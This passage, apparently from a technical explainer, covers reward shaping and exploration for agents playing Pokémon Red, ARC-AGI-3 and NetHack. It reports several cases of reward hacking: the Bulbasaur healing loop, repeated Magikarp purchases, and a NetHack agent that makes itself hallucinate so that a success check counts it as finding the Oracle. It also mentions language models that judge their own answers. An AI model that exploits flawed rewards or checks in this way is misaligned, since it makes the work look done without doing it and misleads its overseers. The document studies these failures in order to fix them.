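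Neither kind of novelty bonus rewards the agent for returning to places it has already seen. Early in the game, the player has to pick up a parcel in the second town and carry it back to the first. Whidden's agent couldn't do this, so he started every game after the delivery.

### What one deposit did

The agent also ran away from every battle at first, because fighting earned it nothing. Whidden therefore added a reward based on the total level of the Pokémon in the agent's party, the up to six Pokémon it carries. This is a *state-difference reward*, which a program computes by comparing the states before and after an action. The agent gains reward when the total level rises and loses reward when it falls.

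The agent now fought battles and caught Pokémon, but it soon ran into trouble at a Pokémon Center, where players can heal their party for free and store Pokémon in a computer. The agent pressed buttons at the computer and deposited part of its party. If it had Pokémon at levels 13, 6 and 4 and deposited the strongest, the party's total level would drop from 23 to 10. At one point per level, the agent would lose 13 points in a single step.

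The learning rule then made all the actions leading up to the deposit less likely, including walking through the door. Whidden explained that losing its Pokémon once made the agent avoid Pokémon Centers in all later games, so it no longer healed its party. GamesRadar reports that this lasted until he changed the rewards again.

The agent could have earned the 13 points back by taking the Pokémon out of storage. This reward is very close to potential-based shaping, with the total level as the potential, so an agent following the best policy would gain almost nothing by avoiding the Center. But an agent early in training hasn't learned that it can withdraw a Pokémon, or that the other counter in the building heals its party, and it can't learn these things once it stops going in.

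The level reward had another side effect. A salesman near Mt. Moon sells a Magikarp, a notoriously weak Pokémon, at a high price. Buying it adds five levels to the party's total at once, and the agent bought it more than 10,000 times during training.

Some of what the agent learned was more useful. The first gym leader, Brock, uses rock-type Pokémon, which are weak against water. The agent discovered this only after a game in which its Squirtle, a water-type Pokémon, had used up every move except a water attack. The agent also learned an odd-looking route to its first wild Pokémon that let it catch the Pokémon with a single Poké Ball every time. This worked because the game's random numbers depend on the player's button presses, so the same presses give the same result.

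### Four rewards and their exchange rates

Whidden later worked with academic researchers on a more systematic study, *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025). They trained agents with PPO on roughly the first fifth of the game, starting after the parcel delivery. The standard agent began with Squirtle. It received the screen, a map of nearby squares it had already visited, its Pokémon's health and levels, and a list of completed story events.

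The map of visited squares matters because the agent gets a reward only for squares it hasn't visited, and a single screen doesn't show which those are.

The researchers added together four rewards. The agent got 2 points for each completed *event*, such as winning an important battle or taking a step in a quest, and 0.005 for each map coordinate it hadn't yet visited in that episode. The healing reward was

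$$R_{\text{heal}} = 2.5 \sum_{i=1}^{6} \frac{\mathrm{HP}_i^{\text{after}} - \mathrm{HP}_i^{\text{before}}}{\mathrm{HP}_i^{\text{max}}},$$

where $\mathrm{HP}_i$ is the health of the party's $i$-th Pokémon. The agent received this reward only when health went up. The level reward depended on the party's total level, $L$:

$$R_{\text{lvl}} = 0.5\,\min\left(L,\ \frac{L-22}{4}+22\right).$$

Each additional level earns a reward of 0.5 until the levels total 22, and a quarter of that afterwards. The researchers chose 22 as a reasonable total for facing the second gym leader, Misty, and reduced the reward above it to discourage endless battles with wild Pokémon.

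The amounts are easier to compare when converted into new map squares:

| What the agent does | Reward | Equivalent in new squares |
|---|---|---|
| Visits a new square | 0.005 | 1 |
| Gains a level, with the party's total above 22 | 0.125 | 25 |
| Gains a level, with the party's total below 22 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Completes an event | 2 | 400 |
| Heals one Pokémon from almost no health to full | 2.5 | 500 |

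A full heal for one Pokémon is therefore worth more than a completed event.

Episodes began with a budget of 10,240 steps, and each completed event added 2,048 more. The team left out the usual entropy bonus because none of the four weights they tried made a significant difference.

### Removing and multiplying the rewards

Pleines and colleagues then changed one thing at a time. They trained each version five times with different random seeds, tested it at 25 points during training and reported results from the best point. They also recorded 30 playthroughs by skilled human players. The seven milestones ranged from reaching Viridian Forest to completing everything in Cerulean City.

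| Version | Milestones (of 7) | Beat Brock | Reached Cerulean City | Squares visited | Heals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human players | 7.00 | 100% | 100% | 1,997 | 23 |
| Standard agent (Squirtle) | 4.19 | 99% | 85% | 4,275 | 13 |
| No level reward | 4.60 | 95% | 79% | 4,560 | 12 |
| No healing reward | 3.94 | 99% | 91% | 5,637 | 1.5 |
| Navigation reward × 10 | 1.04 | 4% | 0% | 3,284 | 0.02 |
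| No navigation reward | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 35 | 0 |
| Charmander | 3.03 | 69% | 53% | 2,871 | 26 |
| Charmander, no healing reward | 3.73 | 94% | 88% | 5,399 | 2.7 |
| Bulbasaur | 2.89 | 95% | 0% | 2,283 | 399 |
| Bulbasaur, no healing reward | 3.18 | 97% | 26% | 4,787 | 8.7 |

Without the navigation reward, the agent visited about 35 squares and reached no milestone. Rewards for events, levels and healing were still available, but most were too far away to find by pressing buttons at random. A navigation reward of only 0.005 per square was enough to get the agent to leave its starting area.

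Multiplying that reward by ten was almost as harmful. A new square was now worth 0.05, so 40 of them were worth as much as an event, and the agent avoided battles and menus to save steps for walking. It beat Brock in only 4 per cent of episodes. Despite the larger reward, it also visited fewer squares than the standard agent, because it could rarely reach the areas beyond Brock and completed too few events to get many extra steps.

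The step budget explains part of this result. An earlier version of the study, *Playing Pokémon Red via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), reports that an agent with the same tenfold reward did reach Cerulean City when every episode lasted 81,920 steps, although it still avoided battles and menus where it could. Whether a weight is too high therefore depends on episode length as well as on the other rewards.

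Removing the level reward gave the best average of any agent, 4.60 milestones, although the five runs varied so much that the improvement over 4.19 may be due to chance. The agent's strongest Pokémon reached about the same level with or without this reward, but the average party shrank from 3.5 Pokémon to 1.6. The level reward had mainly encouraged the agent to catch more Pokémon, much as it had encouraged Whidden's agent to buy Magikarp. A larger party isn't much help this early, but the researchers expect a small one to become a problem later.

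Advancing in Pokémon Red requires visiting new squares, but the number visited is a poor measure of progress. Human players completed every milestone while visiting fewer than half as many squares as the standard agent. The agent without a healing reward visited the most squares of all but made less progress than the standard agent.

The event reward had a weakness too. It gave the same 2 points for an optional event, such as getting a potion from a character, as for an essential one. Agents often skipped Misty, whose badge the player needs later, because they could reach the next city without beating her. The standard agent beat her in only 27 per cent of episodes.

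No agent reached the third gym, which lies behind a small tree. To get past the tree, the player has to find a particular item, use it to teach a suitable Pokémon the move Cut, and select that move from a menu while facing the tree. None of this was necessary earlier in the game. As with the first key in Montezuma's Revenge, an agent pressing random buttons is very unlikely to get the whole sequence right.

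### Getting hurt in order to heal

The agents that started with Bulbasaur, a grass-type Pokémon, beat Brock in 95 per cent of episodes but never got through Mt. Moon, because they had found a better source of reward inside the cave.

Bulbasaur's move Leech Seed drains health from its opponent and gives it to Bulbasaur. The cave is full of Zubats, whose move Leech Life takes health back from Bulbasaur, so a battle between the two can go on almost endlessly. The agent received a healing reward each time Bulbasaur's health rose and no penalty when it fell. When Bulbasaur was close to fainting, the agent went to a Pokémon Center and collected another reward for the full heal.

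If one Pokémon loses half its health and regains it, the agent earns $2.5 \times 0.5 = 1.25$ points, as much as for exploring 250 new squares. The Bulbasaur agents healed 399 times per episode on average, compared with 23 times for human players. Even if each heal had restored only a tenth of Bulbasaur's health, the agents would have earned about 100 points per episode from healing, as much as for completing 50 events.

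Other agents found a similar loop near Pallet Town, where they fought wild Pokémon and then had the player's mother heal the party. This happened in at least one run in five among agents with Charmander, agents with a memory network and agents that could choose their own starter. It helps explain why the averages for these agents are uneven. Agents that chose their own starter beat Brock in 79 per cent of episodes, which is about what we'd expect if four runs nearly always succeeded and the fifth never did.

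The bicycle in the 1990s rode in circles for the same reason, and here, too, charging for losses would cancel the loop:

| | Reward for gains only | Reward for gains, penalty for losses |
|---|---|---|
| Pokémon loses half its health | 0 | −1.25 |
| Pokémon regains it | +1.25 | +1.25 |
| Total after 100 rounds | 125 | 0 |

These totals ignore discounting. With discounting, the agent would lose slightly more reward than it gained in each round, because the loss comes first. Potential-based shaping would correct for this too, using 2.5 times the party's summed health fractions as the potential.

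Penalizing losses removes the incentive to loop, but it might also teach an inexperienced agent to avoid battles, just as Whidden's agent learned to avoid Pokémon Centers. The agent loses some health in most battles before it earns any reward, so it faces large penalties before it has learned how to recover from them.

When Pleines and colleagues removed the healing reward, the standard agent almost never visited a Pokémon Center. Its average fell from 19 visits per episode to 0.04. A player whose whole party faints wakes up at the last Center they used, or in Pallet Town if they haven't used one. The agent's party fainted about as often as before, between nine and ten times per episode, but now it had to walk back from Pallet Town nearly every time. The agent took about 3,500 more steps to reach Cerulean City, and its success rate against Misty fell from 27 to 7 per cent.

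The researchers conclude that removing the healing reward generally made performance worse, except with Bulbasaur. Based on their figures, the effect seems to have depended on how much the agent had been exploiting the reward. The average number of milestones fell for the standard agent, hardly changed for agents that chose their own starter, and rose for agents given Bulbasaur or Charmander. The Charmander agent's gains came early in the game. Without the healing reward, it reached Cerulean City much more often, but it never completed the quest there that opens the way to the next city.

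### Why the agent chose Charmander

In one experiment, the agent started before the parcel delivery and picked its own first Pokémon. It consistently chose Charmander, a fire-type, although Squirtle is the best choice against Brock. Of the three Pokémon on the table, Charmander takes the fewest button presses to reach. Squirtle takes one more press than Charmander, and Bulbasaur takes two more.

Whichever Pokémon the agent picks, it immediately gets 2 points for the event and another 2.5 for the levels, since all three start at level 5. The discount factor was 0.997, so waiting one more step for these 4.5 points reduces their discounted value by $4.5 \times 0.003 = 0.0135$.

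That is very little, but the advantage of Squirtle is worth even less at the moment of choice. Agents needed more than 3,000 steps to beat Brock. After 3,000 steps, the 2 points for doing so are worth

$$2 \times 0.997^{3000} \approx 0.00024.$$

Even if Squirtle guaranteed a win and Charmander a defeat, the 2 points would make up for less than a fiftieth of what the agent loses by making that one extra button press. They would outweigh that loss only if the battle took place within about 1,660 steps.

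With a discount factor of 0.9995, the highest the team tried, the extra press would reduce the discounted reward by about 0.002, and the win would be worth about 0.45. Squirtle would be the better choice if it raised the chance of beating Brock by even one percentage point. But the team settled on 0.997 after trying several values, and a discount factor has to suit the whole game, not just this one decision. The agent also learned from 2,048-step stretches, which made it harder to connect the choice with a battle more than 3,000 steps later.

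Choosing Charmander mostly slows the agent down. When neither agent had a healing reward to exploit, the agent that chose Charmander beat Brock in 94 per cent of episodes and the one that chose Squirtle in 99 per cent, but the Charmander agent took about 11,700 steps and the Squirtle agent 5,500.

### Later agents

David Rubinstein, one of Pleines's co-authors, also worked on an agent meant to play the whole game. *The Environment* explains that this project's program clears its record of visited squares, characters and signs from time to time while the game continues, so that familiar places earn a reward again. An agent that has to return to an earlier town can then earn novelty rewards on the way.

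The agent finished the game, but with a lot of help. The program gave it unlimited money, threw away unneeded items when its bag was full and solved the boulder puzzles. It also taught Pokémon some of the moves needed to get past obstacles. *Results and Concluding Thoughts* reports that the agent had won with any one of these aids switched off, but not yet reliably with all of them off. The team also had to reward the agent for entering particular areas, because it couldn't read the game's text to find out where to go. They liked this reward least of all their additions but saw no way to do without it.

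*PokeRL* (Mudireddy and Patibandla, 2026) focused on the opening minutes of the game, when the agent must leave the house, reach the tall grass and win the first battle. Early agents learned to pace between two squares because they received a small reward for moving. The final version still gives a reward of 0.2 for each square of distance. With the paper's discount factor of 0.999, pacing forever would yield a total discounted reward of about 200 if nothing else changed, compared with a reward of 20 for reaching the tall grass.

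They countered this with penalties for visiting the same square too often, repeating button patterns and returning to the same small area. The share of episodes with loops fell from 41.2 to 4.7 per cent. However, they defined a loop by how often the agent revisited a square or triggered the pattern detector, which is much the same behaviour that the penalties target, so the drop shows that the penalties changed this behaviour, not that the agent made more progress. With the full system, agents left the house in about 65 per cent of episodes, reached the grass in about 60 per cent and won the battle in about half. There are no matching figures for agents without the penalties.

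Removing the distance reward might have been simpler, since the agent already earned at least 1 point for each new square. Large penalties initially made training collapse, and the researchers had to make them about ten times smaller.

Designers can also use rewards to produce different styles of play. *Reward Shaping For Video Game Playing Agents Based on Human Motivations*, a student project, trained nine Pokémon Red agents with rewards based on nine types of human player, such as the "Slayer" and the "Architect".

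Unlike these agents, language models were probably trained on text about Pokémon, so they can predict what a Pokémon Center does before they enter one. According to the LessWrong post *on getting unstuck*, Anthropic's Claude has now finished Pokémon Red, after more than a year of attempts with successive models. Other researchers are trying to reduce the help such agents need. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes a system that lets a language model write its own notes and reusable routines as it plays. The system started without any tools made for the game and reached early to middle milestones in both Pokémon Red and Pokémon Emerald.

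In September 2026, a decision model called Jev, which isn't a language model, finished Pokémon Red in under a week by picking its moves from lists of options. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev still needed a language model, Claude Opus 5, to coach it through dead ends.

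## ARC-AGI-3: rewarding an agent for changing the screen

The designers of the Pokémon Red agents knew the game, so they could reward the agent for beating a gym leader. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small video games from the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps most of them secret, so designers have to choose a reward without knowing what the agent will need to do. Several early entrants relied on whether an action changed the screen, which a program can check in any game.

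The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), describes games in which the player sees a *frame*, a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on any of the 4,096 cells. It gets no instructions and no stated goal. Each game has at least six levels, and the only sign of success is that a level ends and the next one begins. In a game called ls20, for example, the player moves around a map, changes a symbol until it matches another one, and takes it to the exit. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten human testers finished all of it on their first attempt.

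Completing a level is a sparse reward, and it comes too late to help the agent with that level. An agent never returns to a level it has completed, as Dries Smit, who built the winning agent in the first competition, explains in *The Benchmark With No Instructions* (2026), an episode of the podcast Machine Learning Street Talk (MLST). In Montezuma's Revenge, finding the key once helps the agent find it again in the next game, but in ARC-AGI-3, what the agent learns from completing a level is useful only if a later level requires something similar.

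### StochasticGoose

The foundation held a preview competition in July and August 2025, with three public games and three hidden ones. Smit, who works at Tufa Labs, a research lab, had two weeks to enter. He first tried a prediction-error reward, with a network that predicted the next frame. This seemed promising because the games are deterministic, but he couldn't get it to work in time. So he made a simpler assumption, that an action is worth exploring if it changes the frame.

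The resulting agent, StochasticGoose, trains a neural network while it plays. Tufa Labs' *ARC-AGI Challenge 3* describes the method:

1. The network looks at the current frame and estimates, for every key and every click position, the probability $p$ that this action will change the frame.
2. The agent picks an action at random, favouring those with a high $p$. If it decides to click, it then picks a position in the same way.
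3. It stores the frame, the action and a label $y$, which is 1 if the frame changed and 0 if it didn't. It skips exact repeats.
4. The network trains on the stored examples by minimising $-y\log p-(1-y)\log(1-p)$, with a small entropy bonus.
5. When the agent reaches a new level, it deletes the examples and resets the network.

The network learns from labels and is not trained to maximise a return, although Tufa Labs calls the method a simple reinforcement learning approach. Its output $p$ for each action is exactly the Q-value that action would have if an agent received a reward of 1 for every changed frame and had a discount factor of zero. StochasticGoose therefore looks only one step ahead and completes levels by chance.

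The method can greatly improve an agent's odds in games that use clicks. Suppose that only 20 of the 4,096 cells respond, and that a level requires three particular clicks in the right order. An agent that clicks cells at random gets the sequence right about once in 69 billion attempts, while one that clicks at random among the 20 responsive cells gets it right about once in 8,000. The method helps much less in games with four arrow keys, because most key presses move something unless a wall is in the way.

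StochasticGoose won with a score of 12.58 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025). It finished two games and completed 18 levels, but needed 255,964 actions, or more than 14,000 per completed level. In the public game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that did nothing before it learned where to click and began to progress.

The four agents that completed the most levels all used some refined form of random search. A fifth entry, Fluxonian, used a language model and completed only 5 levels. It still scored 8.04 per cent, higher than the runner-up, which completed 13. The score compared each agent's number of actions with a human player's, and Fluxonian used only 11,890.

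### Two rewards for change

StochasticGoose treats all changes alike, whether one cell changes or the whole screen. Roberta Raileanu and Tim Rocktäschel had proposed a more precise state-difference reward in 2020, called RIDE:

$$r^I_t = \frac{\lVert \phi(s_{t+1}) - \phi(s_t) \rVert}{\sqrt{N_{\text{ep}}(s_{t+1})}}.$$

The features $\phi$ come from an encoder trained with an inverse and a forward model, as in the intrinsic curiosity module. The numerator measures how much the action changed those features. Unlike a prediction error, it doesn't shrink just because the agent has learned to predict the change, so opening a door can still earn a reward late in training. The denominator depends on $N_{\text{ep}}$, the number of times the agent has visited the new state during this episode, counting the current visit.

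Tianjun Zhang and colleagues proposed another reward, NovelD, in 2021. It pays for a rise in novelty from one state to the next:

$$r^I_t = \max\{\nu(s_{t+1}) - \alpha\,\nu(s_t),\, 0\} \cdot \mathbb{1}\left[N_{\text{ep}}(s_{t+1}) = 1\right].$$

Here $\nu$ is the novelty of a state, measured by random network distillation, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The last factor is 1 on the first visit to a state in an episode and 0 on later visits. The reward is largest when the agent moves from a familiar state to an unfamiliar one.

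Both formulas include a count that restarts with each episode. To see why, suppose a light switch starts in the off position and each press changes the features by 1. The "on" state has a novelty of 1, the "off" state has a novelty of 0.2, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. For simplicity, the novelty values stay fixed during the episode, as they nearly would if the network trained slowly.

| Press | Switch is now | Change in features only | RIDE | NovelD without the first-visit rule | NovelD |
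|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | off | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | on | 1 | 0.71 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 4 | off | 1 | 0.58 | 0 | 0 |
| Total after 100 presses | | 100 | 24.6 | 45 | 0.9 |

Without the count, the agent can earn reward forever by flipping the switch on and off. The change in features is measured as a distance, so both flips earn positive reward and don't cancel out. The healing reward in Pokémon Red had the same flaw.

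Suppose the agent could instead walk down a long corridor, where each step reaches a new place and changes the features by 0.3. With a discount factor of 0.99, walking forever is worth 30 and flipping the switch forever is worth 100, so an agent without RIDE's count never leaves the switch. With the count, flipping forever is worth only about 22. The best plan is then to press the switch 21 times and leave, because the next press would earn less than 0.3. RIDE makes the loop less attractive but doesn't remove it, whereas NovelD rewards only the first press.

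As in Atari games, counting whole frames is useless if they never repeat. If the screen shows a timer that changes with every action, every count stays at 1 and neither correction has any effect.

### A changed screen is weak evidence of progress

Even a reward that handles repetition correctly doesn't distinguish useful changes from useless ones. Walking into a dead end or taking an action that restarts the level changes the screen as much as walking towards the exit.

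A room with ten switches has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible settings. RIDE gives a full reward for the first visit to each one, even if only one setting opens the door. The agent could press switches a thousand times and reach a new, fully rewarded setting each time, much as Whidden's Pokémon agent collected new combinations of moving water and people.

StochasticGoose could also make the opposite mistake by learning to avoid an action that matters but changes nothing visible. Such actions are possible because the foundation's testing software identifies a game's state by both its frame and hidden information.

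In many Atari games, seeking out new states tended to help an agent progress. Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025) argue in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* that this isn't guaranteed in truly unfamiliar games, where the most interesting states may have nothing to do with the goal.

### Searching a graph instead

Rudakov and colleagues entered the preview with a program that uses no reward and no learning. Like Go-Explore, it records the states it has visited and returns to those it hasn't finished exploring. It divides each frame into connected regions of a single colour and treats each region as one thing to click, which leaves far fewer options than the 4,096 possible clicks. It also hides whatever looks like a status bar, so that a moving timer doesn't make a familiar state look new.

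The program then builds a graph in which each state is a point and each action is an arrow to the state it leads to. Regions that look like buttons, judging by their size, shape and colour, have the highest priority. At each step, the program follows three rules:

1. If the current state has untested actions of high enough priority, try one of them at random.
2. Otherwise, take the shortest known path to a state that does.
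3. If there is no such state, lower the required priority and start again.

This program would press the light switch once from "off" and once from "on". After that, it would press the switch again only as a way to get somewhere else.

With a limit of 4,000 actions per game, the program completed 19 levels across the six preview games, while random play completed 9. Much of the improvement came from dividing the frame into regions. A random agent that clicked on regions instead of single cells did as well as the full program in two of the three public games, vc33 and ft09. Choosing regions gave it no advantage in the third, ls20, because that game is played with arrow keys.

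In full eight-hour runs, the program completed a median of 30 of the 52 levels, including 16 in the three hidden games. StochasticGoose completed 18 levels in the competition, so a systematic search without learning came close. The graph program's official result was only 12 levels because of a bug. When an action reset the level, the program didn't mark that action as tested, so it sometimes chose the same one again and again, restarting the level each time.

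Its main weakness is handling large numbers of states. With ten switches, it has 10,240 combinations of state and action to test. This is why it got stuck in the later levels of ft09 and ls20. It also assumes that the same action in the same visible state always has the same result.

### Harder games and a cost for every action

The full benchmark launched in March 2026 with 25 public games and 110 private ones. The foundation tested the games with random play and required that no level after the first be completed within a million random steps. According to Smit, it also closed the loophole that StochasticGoose had used. In the preview, a click that did nothing left the whole frame unchanged, including the timer bar, but in the new games the timer bar moves even after such a click.

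Every action therefore changes the frame, so every label $y$ is 1. The network learns to give all actions a probability near 1, which makes the agent's choices random again. Hiding the timer bar, as Rudakov and colleagues did, could fix this, but the new scoring rule is harder to get around.

For each completed level, the score is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2,$$

where $a$ is the number of actions the agent took and $h$ is roughly the number that a typical successful human player took on a first attempt. There is a cap on the extra credit for beating the human number, and later levels count for more. An agent that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent.

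People need fewer than five actions to complete the first level of vc33. If StochasticGoose had made 350 useless clicks and then completed the level in five perfect moves, it would have scored $(5/355)^2$, or about 0.02 per cent. Clicks that teach the agent which cells respond lower its score as much as any other action.

MLST's summary of the interview with Smit says the frame-change method "collapsed" under these conditions. Tufa Labs replaced it with a language-model agent called The Duck, which writes and runs Python code to analyse each game. The Duck won the first milestone prize of the 2026 competition in June, and all three winners were language-model agents. The second-placed entry, Reki, still uses a small part of the old idea. ARC Prize reports that it stops clicking on a type of object for the rest of a level if clicking on it never changes anything.

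These agents still played poorly. The Duck scored 1.21 out of 100 on the hidden games, and Reki scored 0.87 (Banwait, 2026, *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*).

### Results in December 2026

The best score by a leading language model was 0.5 per cent when the benchmark launched. By December, such models were scoring at or near 100 per cent, depending on the *harness*, the software that passes the frames to a model and carries out its actions. The foundation's Standard harness lets a model keep its own notes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and compresses long histories.

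| Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | not reported |

The first row comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and the others from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. It did so by turning each game into a short set of logical rules and inventing its own shorthand for tracking the game's state.

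The gap between the columns suggests that much of the difficulty is remembering what earlier actions revealed. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had made this point in July about GPT-5.6 Sol. With its reasoning retained and its history compressed, the model solved all six levels of one game. No leading model on the official leaderboard had got past that game's first level.

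The prize competition is also harder because entries can run for at most nine hours on a single graphics processor, without internet access. Tufa Labs won it with 72.56 per cent. Another top entry scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, states that this system has "no learned exploration policy" and doesn't train on the test games. Its agents test ideas about a game's rules with short bursts of actions, then save the confirmed rules, the rejected ones and any reusable code to files.

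Reinforcement learning is still used, but mostly before the test. After six hours, one of Frieder's submissions switched to a version of the model trained with reinforcement learning. The Tufa Labs team said in the July interview that they were training models on the public games and on many games of their own. They rewarded the models for completing levels, using few actions, writing code that runs and keeping the reasoning short.

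### What prior knowledge replaced

StochasticGoose began every level with no prior knowledge of what a button was and had to learn by clicking. A language model's training data includes many examples of mazes, buttons and keys, so the model can guess from the first frame which object it controls and what the goal might be, then use its actions to check those guesses. The foundation tried to keep cultural knowledge out of the games by banning letters, numbers and recognisable objects. But one member of the Tufa Labs team pointed out that people made the games, so familiar ideas such as mazes got in anyway.

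*Tycho* (2026) reports a run in which Claude Opus 5 completed all 183 levels of the 25 public games in 6,641 actions, or about 36 per level. *Memento 3* (2026) describes an agent that finished the same games in 7,518 actions, 44 per cent of the human total. StochasticGoose needed more than 14,000 actions per level in the preview, several hundred times as many as in either of these runs. The games weren't the same, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

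Prior knowledge helps only if the model can relate it to what is on the screen. Banwait gave Gemini 3.1 Pro the first level of ls20 in four different forms:

| What the model received | Actions used |
|---|---|
| The frame as a table of numbers | 200–300, without finishing |
| An image of the frame | 12–24 |
| An image and a description of its structure | 12 |
| The same, with the ability to write code | 6 |

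People need about 10 actions. With only a table of numbers, the model kept walking into walls, but it navigated the maze easily once it had an image. Banwait tested only one level, and tried each form of input only once, so the exact numbers don't mean much, but a drop from over 200 actions to a few dozen at most is hard to attribute to chance.

The guesses also have to be tested. Banwait's system labels objects by their likely role, such as the player or the goal. On 23 games not used in its design, its guesses from a single frame were right only 6 to 50 per cent of the time. The system therefore presents each role as a guess, along with one action that would confirm or refute it. Testing a wrong guess uses about one action, whereas a model that takes the guess as fact can waste many.

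The Tufa Labs team found that its agents sometimes decided the goal was to empty the energy bar, or to step on the same area ten times, and then found it very hard to abandon the idea. In ls20, agents often solved the puzzle and reached the exit but didn't take the last step up, because they concluded that the square above was outside the maze. A person would try the step anyway, and an agent pressing the four arrow keys at random would probably have taken it within a few moves.

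## Rewards taken from a language model: NetHack agents and models that grade themselves

The language models that played ARC-AGI-3 already knew about mazes, buttons and keys, so they needed little exploration. A language model's knowledge can also help train an agent that plays without the model, if the model judges which events in the game deserve a reward. Some developers let a language model judge its own answers while it trains. Developers then don't have to write a reward for every useful step, but training also rewards whatever the judge wrongly approves.

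### Turning preferences into a reward

NetHack is a dungeon game from the 1980s in which the player explores, fights monsters and collects items. It generates a new dungeon for every game, so an agent can't memorise a route. A novelty bonus also gives little guidance, because so much of what the agent sees is new.

On 10 to 20 per cent of screens, NetHack shows a short message about what has just happened, such as "The door opens." Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023), in *Motif*, turned these messages into a reward in three stages:

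1. They collected messages from the games of other agents and gave Llama 2, a language model from Meta, 500,000 pairs of them. For each pair, Llama 2 wrote down what it knew about NetHack, analysed both messages and picked the one more likely to lead to progress, or neither.
2. They trained a small network to give each message $m$ a score $r(m)$ that fitted these choices.
3. They trained a new agent with PPO, using the scores as its intrinsic reward.

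The second stage assumes that the probability of preferring message $m_1$ to message $m_2$ is

$$P(m_1 \succ m_2) = \frac{e^{r(m_1)}}{e^{r(m_1)} + e^{r(m_2)}}.$$

If the first message scores 1 higher than the second, this is 73 per cent, and if it scores 3 higher, it is 95 per cent. Training adjusts the scores to make Llama 2's actual choices as probable as possible. The agent then receives

$$r^I = \begin{cases} r(m)/N(m)^3 & \text{if } r(m) \ge \epsilon, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

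where $N(m)$ is the number of times the message has appeared in the current episode. The threshold $\epsilon$ is the median score, so the lower half of the scores earn nothing.

Dividing by $N^3$ makes loops almost worthless. The second door the agent opens earns an eighth of what the first earned, and the third earns a twenty-seventh. Even an endless series of identical messages earns only about 1.2 times the reward of the first. Without this division, agents got stuck trying to use weapons and armour, which Llama 2 rated highly but the agents had no action to use.

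### A better score than agents trained on the score

An agent trained only on Motif's reward got a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. Training on the sum of the two rewards raised the score further, in some cases to about double that of the agents whose games had supplied the messages.

The agent trained on the score hurried down the dungeon, where new levels and gold earn points, and met monsters it was too weak to fight. The agent trained on Motif's reward lived longer, killed more monsters and gained more experience. The agent trained on both rewards also went deep, but it fought better than the agent trained on the score alone.

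Klissarov and colleagues think Motif's reward works because it favors actions that can lead to later progress. Opening a door earns no points in the game, but there may be something useful behind it, so the message that the door opens gets a high reward. The reward resembles the potential in potential-based shaping in this respect, but it lacks the guarantee that the optimal policy stays the same, because the agent keeps the reward when it walks back through the door.

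The agent that beat the score-trained agent had some indirect help from the score. Llama 2's prompt included an instruction to favour agents that maximise the score, "for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going down the stairs". Motif still did well without this hint, but noticeably worse. The messages also came from agents that had trained on the score for up to a billion steps, but their skill seems to have mattered little. Removing every message from games that scored above 700 hardly hurt Motif. Performance collapsed only when the limit was lowered to 400, which also left far fewer pairs.

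Motif clearly beat a version that gave every message the same reward, so the language model's preferences did matter. They also made the agent less likely to kill the pet it starts with, which most human players avoid doing. The agent trained on the score killed its pet in 99 per cent of games, because this earns points and stops the pet from taking kills. The agent trained on Motif's reward did so in 33 per cent, although this figure varied widely between runs.

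Changing one sentence in the prompt changed how the agent played. Compared with a prompt that gave no hints, a request to prefer combat led to 150 per cent more kills, and a request to prefer gold led to 106 per cent more gold. The combat prompt also produced rewards for attacking the pet.

### Finding the Oracle by hallucinating

In the "oracle" task, the agent gets a reward of 50 for finding the Oracle, a character who lives several levels down. No agent had made real progress on this task without human demonstrations. An agent trained on the task's reward combined with Motif's succeeded in about 30 per cent of games, yet it almost never left the first level.

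The program that checks for success tests whether a character that looks like the Oracle is near the agent. In NetHack, a hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures. According to Klissarov and colleagues, the agent survived for thousands of turns before it met a yellow mold, killed it and ate the corpse, which made it hallucinate. It then stayed near another monster without fighting back until the monster happened to look like the Oracle.

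An agent trained only on the task's reward didn't discover this trick, and Motif's reward gives nothing for seeing the Oracle. Klissarov and colleagues call this *misalignment by composition*, meaning that two rewards can together lead to bad behaviour that neither causes alone. The flaw was in the task's reward, but without Motif the agent wasn't good enough at surviving to exploit it.

They then changed the check to count success only if the agent was not hallucinating. The agent still found the Oracle in some games, though less often, so Motif does help with the real task.

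Rewording the prompt while keeping nearly the same meaning also removed the trick, and the agent went down the dungeon and found the real Oracle. The two prompts made no significant difference to the ordinary game score, so testing them on that score would not have revealed the problem. The success rate on the oracle task can also mislead. It was much higher with the largest version of Llama 2 than with the two smaller ones, but with the original prompt this probably means that the largest model's agents were better at hallucinating the Oracle.

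### Labels during play, and separate skills

Collecting messages in advance is awkward if no competent agent exists yet. *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback* (Zheng, Henaff and colleagues, 2024) avoided this by having Llama 3.1 label messages as helpful or unhelpful while the agent was learning. The model labelled about 810,000 messages over two billion steps, at most 0.04 per cent of what the agent saw.

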